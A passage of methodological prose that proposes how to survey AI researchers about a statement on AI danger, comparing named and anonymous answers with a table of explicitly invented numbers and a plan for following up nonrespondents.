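The organisers would first need a sampling frame, a list of everyone in the population they want to describe. They could start with people who published at the leading AI conferences in the past three years. Many company researchers publish little, so the organisers would have to add them from professional profiles and report them separately. They should publish the list's length and the rules for compiling it, because nobody can calculate a response rate without them.

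They would then draw a random sample and divide it at random into two halves. Everyone would see the same short statement, with separate questions on the danger and on any proposed remedy. Before answering, people in one half would learn that the organisers would publish their names and answers. People in the other half would answer anonymously. With invented numbers, the results for one question might look like this:

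| | Named half | Anonymous half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invited | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Agreed | 300 (12%) | 500 (20%) |
| Disagreed | 200 (8%) | 250 (10%) |
| Did not answer | 2,000 (80%) | 1,750 (70%) |

The organisers should compare shares of everyone invited. Attaching names removed 40% of the people who agreed and 20% of those who disagreed. Comparing only those who answered makes the effect look small, because agreement among them is 60% in the named half and 67% in the anonymous half. In this example, pressure hides both alarm and doubt, but more alarm. The fall in agreement, 8 points with a standard error of about 1, is far too large to be chance. The fall in disagreement, 2 points with a standard error of 0.8, is less certain, so a survey meant to detect pressure on doubters would need more people.

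The anonymous half should also predict what percentage of their colleagues would agree anonymously and what percentage would agree by name. Comparing both predictions with the results would show whether researchers misjudge their colleagues' opinions, willingness to speak, or both.

Anonymous respondents who agreed could then say whether they would sign the statement publicly and, if not, why. The options should include disliking the wording, never signing letters, doubting that letters work, and fearing an employer, a funder or colleagues, in random order. People may not know their own reasons, but the experiment helps check them. If half of them blame fear but named respondents agree as often as anonymous ones, fear probably matters less than they think.

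Finally, the organisers should choose a random sample of people who didn't answer and try much harder to reach them, asking a single question and offering a larger payment. To identify who is missing without linking names to answers, they could ask everyone who finishes to enter a code from their invitation on a separate website that stores no times. Suppose they contact 200 of the 1,750 missing people in the anonymous half, 120 reply, and 48 of those (40%) agree. If the other missing people are similar, 700 of the 1,750 agree. Adding the original 500 gives 1,200 of the 2,500 invited, or 48%, compared with 67% of those who answered the first time. The 80 people who still didn't reply could have different views, so the organisers should report how much the result would change if all of them agreed or none did.
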